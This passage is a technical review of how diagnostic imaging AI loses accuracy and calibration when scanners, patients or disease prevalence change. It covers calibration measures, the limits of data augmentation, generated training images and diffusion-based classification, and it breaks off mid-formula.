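# Robustness and calibrated uncertainty of diagnostic imaging AI when patient images vary

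## How patient images vary and what a calibrated prediction is

Diagnostic imaging AI is software that takes a medical image (a chest X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, a photograph of a mole, a stained slice of tissue) and returns a diagnosis, usually with a probability. Most current systems rely on deep learning. Developers give a neural network many images with known diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match those diagnoses. Hospitals then use the model on images of other patients, often taken on different machines.

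Those new images may differ from the training images in ways unrelated to disease, which may reduce the model's accuracy. *Robustness* is how well a model keeps its accuracy when the images change. The model's *calibration*, or how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right, can also be poor. For example, only 70% of the diagnoses to which it assigns a 90% probability may be correct. Poor robustness and poor calibration do the most harm together, because a clinician is unlikely to notice a drop in accuracy while the stated probabilities stay high.

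### From pixels to a probability

A computer stores a greyscale X-ray as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A neural network passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds its inputs, using weights fixed during training, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each possible diagnosis. Logits can take any value, so a final step called the softmax converts them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the largest of these probabilities as the model's *confidence*, and most later work does the same.

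Suppose a skin-lesion model chooses among melanoma, benign mole and harmless keratosis, and one photograph yields the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model outputs "melanoma" with confidence 0.67.

This arithmetic does not ensure that 67% of such answers are right. Training lowers a loss that penalises a low probability for the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, the loss can still fall if those probabilities move closer to 1, so confidence keeps rising after accuracy has stopped improving. Guo and colleagues offered this as a likely but unproven explanation for their results on everyday photographs. A 110-layer network was more accurate than an old five-layer network, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while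 the old network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

The proposed remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant, which developers choose using images held back from training. With a constant of 2, the logits above become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in melanoma drops from 0.67 to 0.51, but the diagnosis stays the same. The method is limited in medical use because it assumes that the held-back images and later ones come from the same distribution.

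More recent work qualifies the 2017 result. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical. Models that started from a foundation model (a large network already trained on a broad collection of images) were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and changed images. But steps that improved calibration on changed images often worsened it on familiar ones.

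### Where the variation comes from

It is easiest to follow an image from the patient to the stored file.

Images vary partly because patients' bodies differ. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of a brain-tumour model that researchers train mostly on older patients and clinics then use on people of other ages, whose brains differ in size and appearance. Patients also move, and a breath taken during a chest scan blurs the lung near the diaphragm and can obscure a small nodule.

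The operator decides how the patient lies or stands, which affects the image. The heart looks larger on a bedside chest X-ray taken from the front than on a standard one taken from behind, even though the heart itself hasn't changed. *RadEdit* (2023) lists positioning and the markings that staff place on films among the things that differ between hospitals. The choice of camera also affects the image. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) combined three public collections of retinal photographs, one of high quality and two with many poorer images, including pictures taken with phones.

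Images also vary with the scanner. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* notes that scanners from two makers produce images of the same tumour that a radiologist can read equally well but that differ numerically. MRI scanners differ in magnet strength too. Castro and colleagues describe a model that researchers develop on a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and a clinic then uses with conventional 1.5-tesla scanners, which produce images of different quality.

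In CT the corresponding setting is the X-ray dose, and a lower dose produces a grainier image. *Impact of CT dose on AI performance* describes an experiment in which Meyer and colleagues isolated this effect by mixing the signals from a scanner's two X-ray tubes in different proportions. This gave images of the same anatomy at seven dose levels, from 25% to 100% of the clinical dose. Only 11% of the texture and shape measurements they computed stayed consistent across all dose and reconstruction settings. These measurements were hand-designed, not the outputs of a deep network, so the 11% figure describes their stability rather than how many diagnoses change. *Impact of CT Intensity and Contrast Variability on Deep-Learning-Based Lung-Nodule Detection*, a review of 100 studies, reports that in several of them sensitivity (the share of real nodules found) fell by 15 to 18% for nodules of 6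 mm or less on low-dose scans.

Software reconstructs a CT image from X-ray measurements, and a filter called the kernel sets the balance between sharpness and grain. Kernels are not standardized, even for a single task. For lung cancer screening, *Towards optimized CT lung cancer screening scan protocols* suggests "lung or bone" on GE scanners, Br60 on one Siemens model and Br40 on another. Some newer scanners reconstruct images with deep learning, and *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a diagnostic model trained on conventionally reconstructed images may do worse on images reconstructed this way.

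Tissue slides also vary in colour. Laboratories dye tissue so that cell nuclei turn blue-purple and the rest pink, but the shade depends on the recipe, the batch of dye and the time in the bath, so two slides of the same tumour can look visibly different. Saving the image as a JPEG then discards fine detail in blocks of eight by eight pixels, and strong compression can smooth away the faint texture on which a diagnosis depends.

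### Kinds of distribution shift

Write x for an image and y for its diagnosis. Training data come from a distribution p_train(x, y) and the images met in use come from p_test(x, y). *Distribution shift* is any difference between the two. A joint distribution can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a diagnosis given the image. p(x|y) describes how images of patients with a given diagnosis look, and p(y) is how common each diagnosis is. It matters which of these terms changes.

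In *covariate shift* the images change and the relation between image and diagnosis does not:

p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), while p_train(y|x) = p_test(y|x)

*Improving Robustness and Reliability in Medical Image Classification* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) both define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images while the relationship between an image's appearance and the disease stays the same. The second paper lists scanners, protocols and patient populations as the usual causes. For example, when a clinic replaces its X-ray machine, its images may all come out slightly darker, but an image with a given appearance still points to the same disease.

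Castro and colleagues use the term *prevalence shift* for a change in how common the disease is, p(y), while the way sick and healthy patients appear in images, p(x|y), stays fixed. The correct probability of disease for a given image then changes too. For example, a shadow on the lung might appear in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If half of all patients are sick, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the shadow an 89% chance of disease (0.40 out of 0.45). If one in twenty is sick, the chance is 30% (0.04 out of 0.135). A model that is well calibrated in a specialist clinic will therefore overstate the chance of disease in a screening programme, where fewer patients are sick, even if the two sites use identical scanners.

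Definitions of prevalence shift are not fully consistent in the literature. Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) write that it leaves p(y|x) unchanged. But if p(y|x) is fixed, p(y) can change only when p(x) does, which would make prevalence shift a case of covariate shift. Their experiments resample patients by diagnosis, which fits the definition of Castro and colleagues better.

In *annotation shift*, the labels change. One hospital grades an image as moderate disease, while another, with a different grading policy or less experienced readers, grades the same image as mild. So p(y|x) differs between the hospitals because y has a different meaning at each. Castro and colleagues see no clear technical solution beyond partly redoing the labels.

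Covariate shift is a somewhat idealised description of a change of scanner. Castro and colleagues add a variable z for the patient's real anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. A new scanner changes p(x|z), which they call acquisition shift and distinguish from covariate shift. The distinction matters when the new scanner loses information. If noise in a low-dose scan hides small nodules, a scan with no visible nodule carries a higher risk of cancer than a similar-looking scan at full dose, so p(y|x) has changed. Most work on robustness, including that of Shen and colleagues, still uses "covariate shift" for changes in machine and image quality, and the term fits well enough as long as the disease remains visible.

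These distinctions matter because the remedies differ, and the wrong one can do damage. A light correction of the output probabilities can often repair prevalence shift, but the same correction applied to a covariate shift may make calibration much worse, as Roschewitz and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper. They also tested how easily a hospital could detect each kind of shift. On sets of 250 mammography exams with an altered mix of scanners, comparing the model's outputs with earlier outputs detected the change only 25% of the time. Comparing features that a trained network extracted from the images detected it at least 80% of the time.

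In practice, several kinds of shift usually occur together. In the 2025 comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues, the mammography test changes only the scanner and the tissue-slide test only the stain, but the chest X-ray and retina tests change scanner, population and prevalence all at once, so a fall in performance on them has no single cause. Castro and colleagues note that nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data. Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, is the usual attempt to supply some of the missing variation.

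### Ranking, calibration and doubt about one image

Telling sick patients from healthy ones, giving calibrated predictions over a group, and estimating the uncertainty about one patient's image are separate abilities that are easily confused. A model can be good at one and poor at the others.

*Discrimination* is a model's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. The AUROC is also the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. If two sick patients receive 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones receive 0.6 and 0.1, the sick patient has the higher probability in three of the four possible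 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no patient would then appear to need treatment. They also tested ADNEX, a risk model for ovarian tumours, on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the roughly 353 expected from the model's probabilities. Doctors often use a 10% risk as the threshold for choosing more extensive surgery, and 20 women with cancer fell below it. When they refitted the probabilities to these data, sensitivity at that threshold improved, but the order of the patients, and so the AUROC, could not change. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence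 that a threshold on the probabilities will work. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer clinicians, likewise advises against treating a model as ready for use if its AUC is high but its calibration is poor and it offers no net benefit to decisions.

Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p is correct. Out of 100 diagnoses given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. This definition concerns confidence in whichever diagnosis the model outputs, while Van Calster and colleagues ask whether the stated probability of disease matches its frequency. The two criteria can give different results for a rare disease. Nearly all outputs are "healthy" with high confidence, and that confidence can closely match how often these outputs are correct even when the probabilities for the few sick patients are far off.

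Calibration is also a property of a group. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of 100 images and is right on 80 is perfectly calibrated on them, but its scores don't help find the 20 errors. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* (Chen, Liu and Cheng, 2026) likewise distinguishes calibration, which compares probabilities with frequencies in a population or subgroup, from uncertainty quantification, which concerns an individual prediction. To find the errors, a clinician needs a score that varies between images and is higher where an error is more likely. The simplest such score is based on the model's confidence, and others are computed from several models or several sampled answers.

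Uncertainty about an image can come from two sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. A four-millimetre spot on a grainy scan may be a nodule or a vessel seen end-on, and more training images would not settle which, though a sharper scan or a biopsy might. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A child's chest X-ray may be clear to a paediatric radiologist but a poor input for a model trained only on adults, and in this case more training data would help. Chen and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty may increase under distribution shift, which is why it gets so much attention in work on new scanners and hospitals. A single softmax output does not separate the two types. A confidence of 0.55 may reflect an ambiguous image or an unfamiliar one, and an unfamiliar image can also receive a confidence of 0.99.

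### Measuring calibration error

The commonest summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the images:

ECE = sum over bins of (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

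For example, a model classifies 100 images. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and 48 answers are right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and 26 answers are right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is best, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

This figure does not show the direction of the error. The model was overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot, which graphs observed frequency against stated probability and makes such a reversal easy to see.

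The ECE also depends on how the images are binned. If all 100 images above go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.78, the accuracy is 0.74 and the ECE is 0.04, half its earlier value, though the model hasn't changed. Roschewitz and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, count this dependence as a major limitation and add that small test sets make the measure unstable. For example, in a bin of ten images with confidence 0.85, the closest possible accuracies are 0.8 and 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 0.05.

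A more basic weakness of the ECE is that a model can score perfectly without being useful. If half the patients in a test set are sick, a model that always outputs 50% has an ECE of zero because its prediction matches the proportion who are sick. However, its output does not help a clinician distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

The *Brier score* guards against this. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. It needs no bins, and lower is better. The model that always outputs 50% scores 0.25 on a balanced test, while a perfect model scores 0. For several possible diagnoses, *MVC-Bench* (2026) describes comparing the whole list of probabilities with a list that has 1 for the true diagnosis and 0 elsewhere. If a paper sums the squared gaps over all classes, the score for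 a two-class problem is twice the yes-or-no value, so the formula is worth checking before comparing scores between papers.

The Brier score mixes discrimination with calibration, and this has a cost of its own. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* warns that it may favour a miscalibrated model that separates patients well over one with better calibration and only average discrimination. Three invented models, on a test where half the patients are sick, show how the measures disagree:

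| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Outputs 80% or 20%, on the correct side for 80% of sick and of healthy patients | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Outputs 70% for every sick patient and 30% for every healthy one | 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The last model has the worst ECE and the best Brier score. For most purposes the Brier score's ranking is probably the better one here, since the last model makes no errors and a simple correction would fix its probabilities. But the Brier score of 0.09 alone doesn't show that the probabilities need correcting.

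Brier scores also depend on how common the disease is. A model that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients are sick and 0.09 when one in ten is sick, even though it is no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Scores from hospitals with different case mixes are therefore not directly comparable.

Both measures describe only the images in the test set, and a flawed test set can make a model look much better than it is. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) compares two ways of splitting brain scans into training and test sets. When all of a patient's images were kept in the same set, a standard network had an ECE of 0.0321 and a Brier score of 0.0879. When the scans were split by image, so that the same patient could appear in both sets, the figures fell to 0.0034 and 0.0224. Three other networks showed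 the same pattern. Both splits used the same collection of scans, and the study did not test calibration on patients from an independent clinic.

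## Why altering training images in fixed ways leaves gaps

Data augmentation rotates, brightens or blurs each training image and keeps the original diagnosis, so nobody has to scan another patient or label another image. It often works well when later images differ from the training images in ways that resemble these alterations, but it is much less reliable for other changes.

### The average that training minimises

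Ordinary training looks for a model f with the lowest average loss over n labelled images:

(1/n) × sum over i of ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an image, y_i is its diagnosis, and ℓ is the loss on that image. Augmentation puts a second average inside this one. Developers choose a list T of alterations with a range of strengths for each, and the program draws an alteration t from T each time it loads an image:

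(1/n) × sum over i of E_{t~T} [ ℓ(f(t(x_i)), y_i) ]

E is the average over those draws. Suppose T has two equally likely entries, "leave unchanged" and "darken by 20%". If the loss on one X-ray is 0.2 unchanged and 1.0 darkened, the average loss is 0.6, and most of the possible improvement would come from reducing the loss on the darkened copy.

The formula gives every altered copy the original label y_i, which is correct only if no alteration changes the diagnosis that the image supports, that is, if p(y|t(x)) = p(y|x). The average also covers only images that T can produce. A low value therefore carries over to a new hospital if that hospital's images look like training images altered at strengths within the chosen ranges. The formula does not directly constrain how the model handles any other image.

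### Where a fixed list falls short

The simplest gap arises when the list of alterations omits a way that real images vary. For example, switching to a sharper CT reconstruction kernel changes both edges and grain, which rotations, flips and brightness changes do not reproduce. Longer lists also have gaps. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs on scans, applies eight alterations by default, including rotation, noise, blur and contrast changes. *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* (Vaish, Meister and colleagues, 2025) points out that such standard lists omit several MRI faults, including uneven brightness from a badly calibrated coil, ghost copies of the anatomy and stripes from radio-frequency spikes. Tests can have similar gaps. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that researchers had never tested RobustAugMix,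 an earlier method for making models robust, on simple increases or decreases in contrast.

Training can also include the right alteration at the wrong strength. If training copies are at most 10% darker than the originals and a new detector produces images 30% darker, training has not covered that much darkening. Developers could widen the range but have little to guide them. Vaish and colleagues found a lack of quantitative studies on how severe such variations are in medical images, so they relied on the judgement of experienced MRI technicians.

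Combinations of alterations are even harder to cover, and one new scanner may change noise, contrast and sharpness at once. Ten alterations at five strengths each give about 9.8 million combinations (5^10), or about 60 million (6^10) if each alteration may also be absent. Making 100 training passes over 100,000 images produces 10 million altered copies, so each of the 9.8 million combinations would appear about once on average, on one patient's image. This somewhat overstates the problem, because a model that performs well on one combination will often perform well on similar ones.

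The last failure is that altering an image can make its label wrong. A mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the right, which would be an abnormal finding in a real patient. A strong blur can remove a small nodule while the label still reads "nodule", and this can harm calibration even when accuracy doesn't change. Suppose half the patients in a training set have a nodule, all of them visible, and blurring hides the nodule in one-fifth of those patients' copies. Out of 100 copies, 60 then show no nodule, and 10 of those are labeled "nodule". A model that cannot tell blurred copies from sharp ones will learn to give a scan with no visible nodule a 17% chance of disease, when the correct figure for the original scans is zero. It still classifies these scans as "healthy", so its accuracy on them is unchanged.

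### Comparisons on medical images

*A Critical Appraisal of Data Augmentation Methods for Imaging-Based Medical Diagnosis Applications* (Pattilachan, Demir and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning about brightness and contrast changes. The researchers trained a network to sort pancreatic MRI scans into normal, low-grade and high-grade categories of a type of cyst that can become cancerous. The baseline reached an accuracy of 61.7%. Five popular augmentation methods, all designed for everyday photographs, lowered it to between 51.0% and 55.3%. One of them, RandAugment, applies alterations drawn at random from a list. Its accuracy rose from 55.3% to 61.7%, matching the baseline, when the researchers removed the intensity changes from the list and kept only the geometric ones.

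The authors conclude that intensity changes destroy texture that the diagnosis needs. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each accuracy had a spread of 8 to 13 percentage points, as large as most of the differences between them, and the paper reports no significance test. Accuracy did move in the same direction with all five methods. The experiment also didn't isolate a change of scanner, so it is evidence about the harm augmentation can do to ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the same methods would have helped at another hospital.

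Vaish and colleagues tested that kind of change more directly. Their models outline the heart's chambers and muscle or the zones of the prostate on MRI, a task called segmentation. They scored the models with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas (1 is perfect). They tested the models on scans altered in 14 ways at five strengths, and on unaltered scans from other collections.

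They added two unusual methods to nnU-Net's eight defaults. MixUp blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x_mix = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j, and y_mix = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

With λ = 0.7, the new image is 70% one patient's image and 30% another's. Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation (AFA) adds a faint wave pattern of random frequency to the image without changing its label. Neither method imitates a patient or scanner that a radiologist would recognise.

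| Alterations in training | Heart: original test | Heart: altered test | Heart: other centres | Prostate: original test | Prostate: altered test | Prostate: other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.755 | – | 0.789 | 0.705 | – |
| Eight defaults | 0.925 | 0.801 | 0.870 | 0.825 | 0.730 | 0.705 |
| Defaults + MixUp | 0.924 | 0.842 | 0.880 | 0.832 | 0.758 | 0.737 |
| Defaults + AFA | 0.920 | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.718 |
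| Defaults + both | 0.921 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.732 |

The default training alterations raised scores on both the original and the altered scans, but left a large gap between the two. The two extra methods closed about half of that gap for the heart.

The gains were smaller on real scans from elsewhere. For the heart, adding both methods gained 0.061 on artificially altered scans but 0.010 on scans from other centres. There was little room to improve on the other centres' scans, since the best model trained on that collection scored 0.882. The prostate scans are a better test because they left more room. A model trained on the second prostate collection scored 0.826 there, against 0.705 for the model with default alterations, and MixUp recovered only about a quarter of that difference.

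The paper goes too far in describing the 14 test alterations as never seen in training. Rotation, scaling, blurring and contrast changes are in both the test and nnU-Net's default training alterations. AFA also adds energy at a single frequency, much as a radio-frequency spike does during an MRI scan, so it closely resembles at least one test alteration. Still, the two methods together improved results for all 14 alterations, including ghosting and missing measurements, which look less like either method.

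### Similarity and its limits as a guide

This kind of resemblance had already proved important for everyday photographs. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports that training on shifted and rotated copies of images helped a model handle motion blur, although none of the training images had any. Training on colour changes did not help with motion blur. Slightly shifted copies of a photograph look blurred when they are overlaid.

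To measure the resemblance, they passed images through a trained network and took the list of numbers in its last hidden layer, written g(x). They described an alteration t by the average shift it causes in those numbers:

v(t) = average over images of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

The distance between a training scheme A and a type of test damage C is then the distance from C's average to the *nearest* alteration that the scheme produces:

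d(A, C) = min over a in A of ‖v(a) − average over c in C of v(c)‖

The reason for using the nearest alteration is that a few relevant examples are often enough. When a model was trained on a mixture of images with motion blur and images with speckled noise, its error on noisy photographs stayed low until almost none of the training images were noisy.

Mintun and colleagues then built 512 schemes from every subset of nine basic alterations and tested them on 15 types of damage. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error exceeded 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary images that their measure represents it poorly.

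They also built a new test from types of damage chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark of artificially damaged photographs. They matched its difficulty so that a model with only default augmentation had about the same error rate on both (58.1% on the old test, 57.7% on the new one). Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, lost nearly all its advantage on the new test, with its error rising from 49.3% to 56.6%. AugMix, which overlays several chains of random alterations, went from 49.2% to 52.4% and kept more than half of its advantage. Robust models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new test. So a high score on a damage benchmark may largely reflect how closely the alterations used in training match those in the benchmark.

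Real changes may differ from any artificial damage. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 models under 213 test conditions, some artificial and some made of unmodified photographs that other researchers had collected differently. A more accurate model usually does better everywhere, so they subtracted that effect and called the remainder *effective robustness*:

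ρ(f) = acc_2(f) − β(acc_1(f))

Here acc_1 is accuracy on the standard test, acc_2 is accuracy on the changed test, and β gives the acc_2 that ordinary models with the same acc_1 typically reach. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 68% on the changed test, a model that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

Robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, and most techniques gave no robustness to natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied image collections, though the gains were small. On newly collected photographs, the best of the highly accurate models gained 2.1 points, and one model trained on 300 million images lost 0.23 points.

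By contrast, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a very strong correlation between performance on artificially damaged images and on real driving scenes in adverse conditions. This and the earlier findings could both be right if, as Mintun and colleagues had already suggested, robustness carries over where the real and artificial changes look alike. Simulated fog looks much like real fog, whereas a new collection of photographs differs from the old one in ways that no filter reproduces. The driving-scene study also correlated raw performance, so its result may partly reflect that better models do better on both tests.

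For medical images, this suggests that augmentation should work well against changes in noise, blur and brightness, but less well when another hospital's patients also differ in anatomy. This fits the results of Vaish and colleagues, who attribute much of the difficulty with the prostate to its large variation between patients.

### Making the list broader

Augmentation is still worth using. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on robustness to image damage, summarises earlier work as showing that augmentation consistently helps. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many irrelevant alterations does little harm as long as a relevant one is present, which favours long and varied lists. The pancreas results are a reason to check that each alteration is safe for the organ and scan being studied.

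A fixed list of training alterations works better when it draws on knowledge of how medical images go wrong. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) simulated faults typical of each kind of medical image and used them as training alterations. This outperformed standard methods overall, and it still did so in a k-fold evaluation meant to keep the method from benefiting from training on the faults used to test it.

Random colour changes to training images target the main source of variation in tissue slides, which is that laboratories' dyes differ in shade. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tested models for detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Their best model, which combined colour changes with computer-generated images, was 48.5% more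 accurate in relative terms than a model with no augmentation, but only 3.2% more accurate than one with colour changes alone. Colour changes alone must therefore have raised accuracy by about 44%, so this simple, well-targeted alteration accounted for most of the benefit.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examined the features that large pre-trained networks compute from slides of the same tissue scanned on different scanners. It concludes that properly correcting for scanner differences requires retraining deep inside the network, even though changing the scanner appeared to shift all the features by nearly the same amount, which would suggest simply subtracting the difference afterwards.

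### Generated images as training data

Developers can also train a generator to produce new images instead of altering real ones. *Deep Learning Approaches for Data Augmentation in Medical Imaging* (Kebaili, Lapuyade-Lahorgue and Ruan, 2023) reviews the main types. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Their images can look realistic but may repeat a few patterns. Variational autoencoders, which compress images and rebuild them, produce more varied images, but these tend to be blurry. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, produce images that are both realistic and varied but require a lot of computation.

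Ktena and colleagues first trained diffusion models on labelled images from one source, plus any unlabelled images they had. They then used the models to generate images with a specified diagnosis and, in some experiments, a specified hospital or patient group, to produce more examples of scarce groups. Finally, they trained a diagnostic model on real and generated images together.

The largest gains came in dermatology. One experiment kept at most 100 training images from one sex and tested on 6,639 images from Australia. Sensitivity for high-risk conditions such as melanoma rose by 63.5% relative to the baseline, while RandAugment alone did not help on the Australian images. The design favoured the generator because the generator had learned from unlabelled images of the Australian and Colombian populations used for testing, and because the sex that was scarce in training was over-represented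 in the Australian set. The result is good evidence that unlabelled images from a new site are useful, but weaker evidence that a generator can help at a site whose images it has not learned from.

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, explain why this distinction matters. Call the distribution of the training images P and the distribution at the hospital that will use the model Q. Generated images help if they lower the expected loss on Q:

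L_Q(model trained with generated images) < L_Q(model trained without them)

A generator that learns only from the training set imitates P. If every scan in that set came from one scanner, the generator has no information about how another scanner renders the same tumour, and generating more samples does not add any. The samples may also exaggerate any imbalance in the training set. Kulynych and colleagues accept that such images can still smooth the boundary between diagnoses, which makes the model less dependent on quirks of individual images (regularisation). But they see no systematic remedy for distribution shift without outside information.

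The chest X-ray experiment of Ktena and colleagues is a partial counterexample. Their generator was not trained on images from the collection used for the external test, yet its images raised the average AUROC on that collection by 5.2% in relative terms, a larger gain than on familiar images. Regularisation may explain this, and Ktena and colleagues describe diffusion models as a form of it. The generator also learned from X-rays with uncertain labels, which the diagnostic model did not use. So the gaps a generator inherits do not rule out a gain on images from other collections, but they make the size of that gain hard to predict.

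Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, measured how much a generator helps a classifier when it learns only from the classifier's own training set. They combined four generators with four types of classifier on six image collections, two of them medical. Accuracy rose in some combinations and fell in others. Conventional alterations matched most of the largest gains when they used the same number of added images and training steps.

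Their theory helps explain the losses. Let G be the distribution of generated images, and let d_TV(P, G) be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and G assign to any event. For any classifier f, the error rates R on real and generated images satisfy

|R_P(f) − R_G(f)| ≤ d_TV(P, G)

If half the training mixture is generated and d_TV is 0.2, a classifier's error rate on real images can exceed its error rate on the mixture by up to 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points. A better generator makes this gap smaller, but even a perfect one, with d_TV = 0, would only supply more images like those from P, the source of the training images. Kua and Song tested on each collection's own test set, so their results apply to the favourable case where test images come from the same source as the training images, not to a move to another hospital.

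Poor generators remain a practical problem. Khan (2026), in *Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?*, added 500 GAN images per class to 1,400 real ones. Their Fréchet Inception Distance ranged from 209 to 314. This measure compares real and generated images through a trained network's features, and a perfect match scores 0. Three of Kua and Song's generators scored 11 or less on small everyday photographs, though scores from different collections are only roughly comparable. Khan concludes that nobody should assume a benefit without testing for it. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) examined photographs of simulated injuries and found that altered real images stayed close to the real data and filled gaps between examples, while images from two well-known generators tended to form separate clusters.

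Bringing in outside information is more promising. *Re-mixing Embeddings for Patient Augmentation in Data Scarce Multiple Instance Learning* (Dasdelen, Ozlugedik and colleagues, 2026) studied leukaemia diagnosis, where each patient's input is a large set of blood-cell images. Rotating each cell image does not create a new patient, because patients differ in their mix of cells. The researchers removed all healthy people from the training set, learned the typical healthy mix from a second collection, and assembled 37 artificial healthy people from the leukaemia patients' cells. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 0.78, close to the 0.83 obtained with the real healthy people and better than the 0.66 obtained by importing healthy cases from the second collection. Both collections came from the same Munich laboratory, so the study did not test whether the method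 works with information from a different site.

General-purpose image generators are another outside source, because they were trained on far more than one hospital's files. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) tested one of them, Nano Banana, by training chest X-ray, retinal photograph and CT models only on its images and validating them on real ones. It concludes that such images can complement real data, not that they can replace it. *CLUE* (2025), which describes a generator designed to control variety, also reports better results on an external test set after adding the generator's images.

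In each case, a developer needs labelled images from the target hospital to know whether the added images helped. Testing on held-back images from the training hospital is not enough, because an improvement there may vanish or reverse at the target hospital. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may also produce wrong images for a diagnosis and so lead the model to make confident mistakes. Kulynych and colleagues point out that developers often use generated images because they lack target data. But checking takes fewer images than training, and they consider generated images a viable option for a hospital that has a few hundred labelled cases when training would take thousands.

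## How diffusion models generate candidate diagnoses

A diffusion model can produce a diagnosis directly by turning random noise into a short list of numbers, one for each possible diagnosis, with the patient's image as a guide. Each run starts from different noise and gives a slightly different list, so a single image can yield many *prediction candidates*. A program can average these candidates, and disagreement among them may indicate uncertainty about that image. A second group of methods uses a diffusion model that generates images and picks the diagnosis under which the model best reconstructs the patient's image.

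### Adding noise to a label

Most work in the first family builds on *CARD* (classification and regression diffusion), a method that Han, Zheng and Zhou (2022) introduced for everyday photographs and tables of data. The method represents the true diagnosis as a vector with 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. In a tuberculosis test, the label is (1, 0) for a patient with tuberculosis and (0, 1) for a patient without it. An ordinary classifier, trained beforehand, makes a first guess f(x) from the image x, such as (0.7, 0.3).

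Training mixes noise into the true label y_0 over 1,000 steps. Step t is

y_t = √(1 − β_t) · y_{t−1} + (1 − √(1 − β_t)) · f(x) + √β_t · ε

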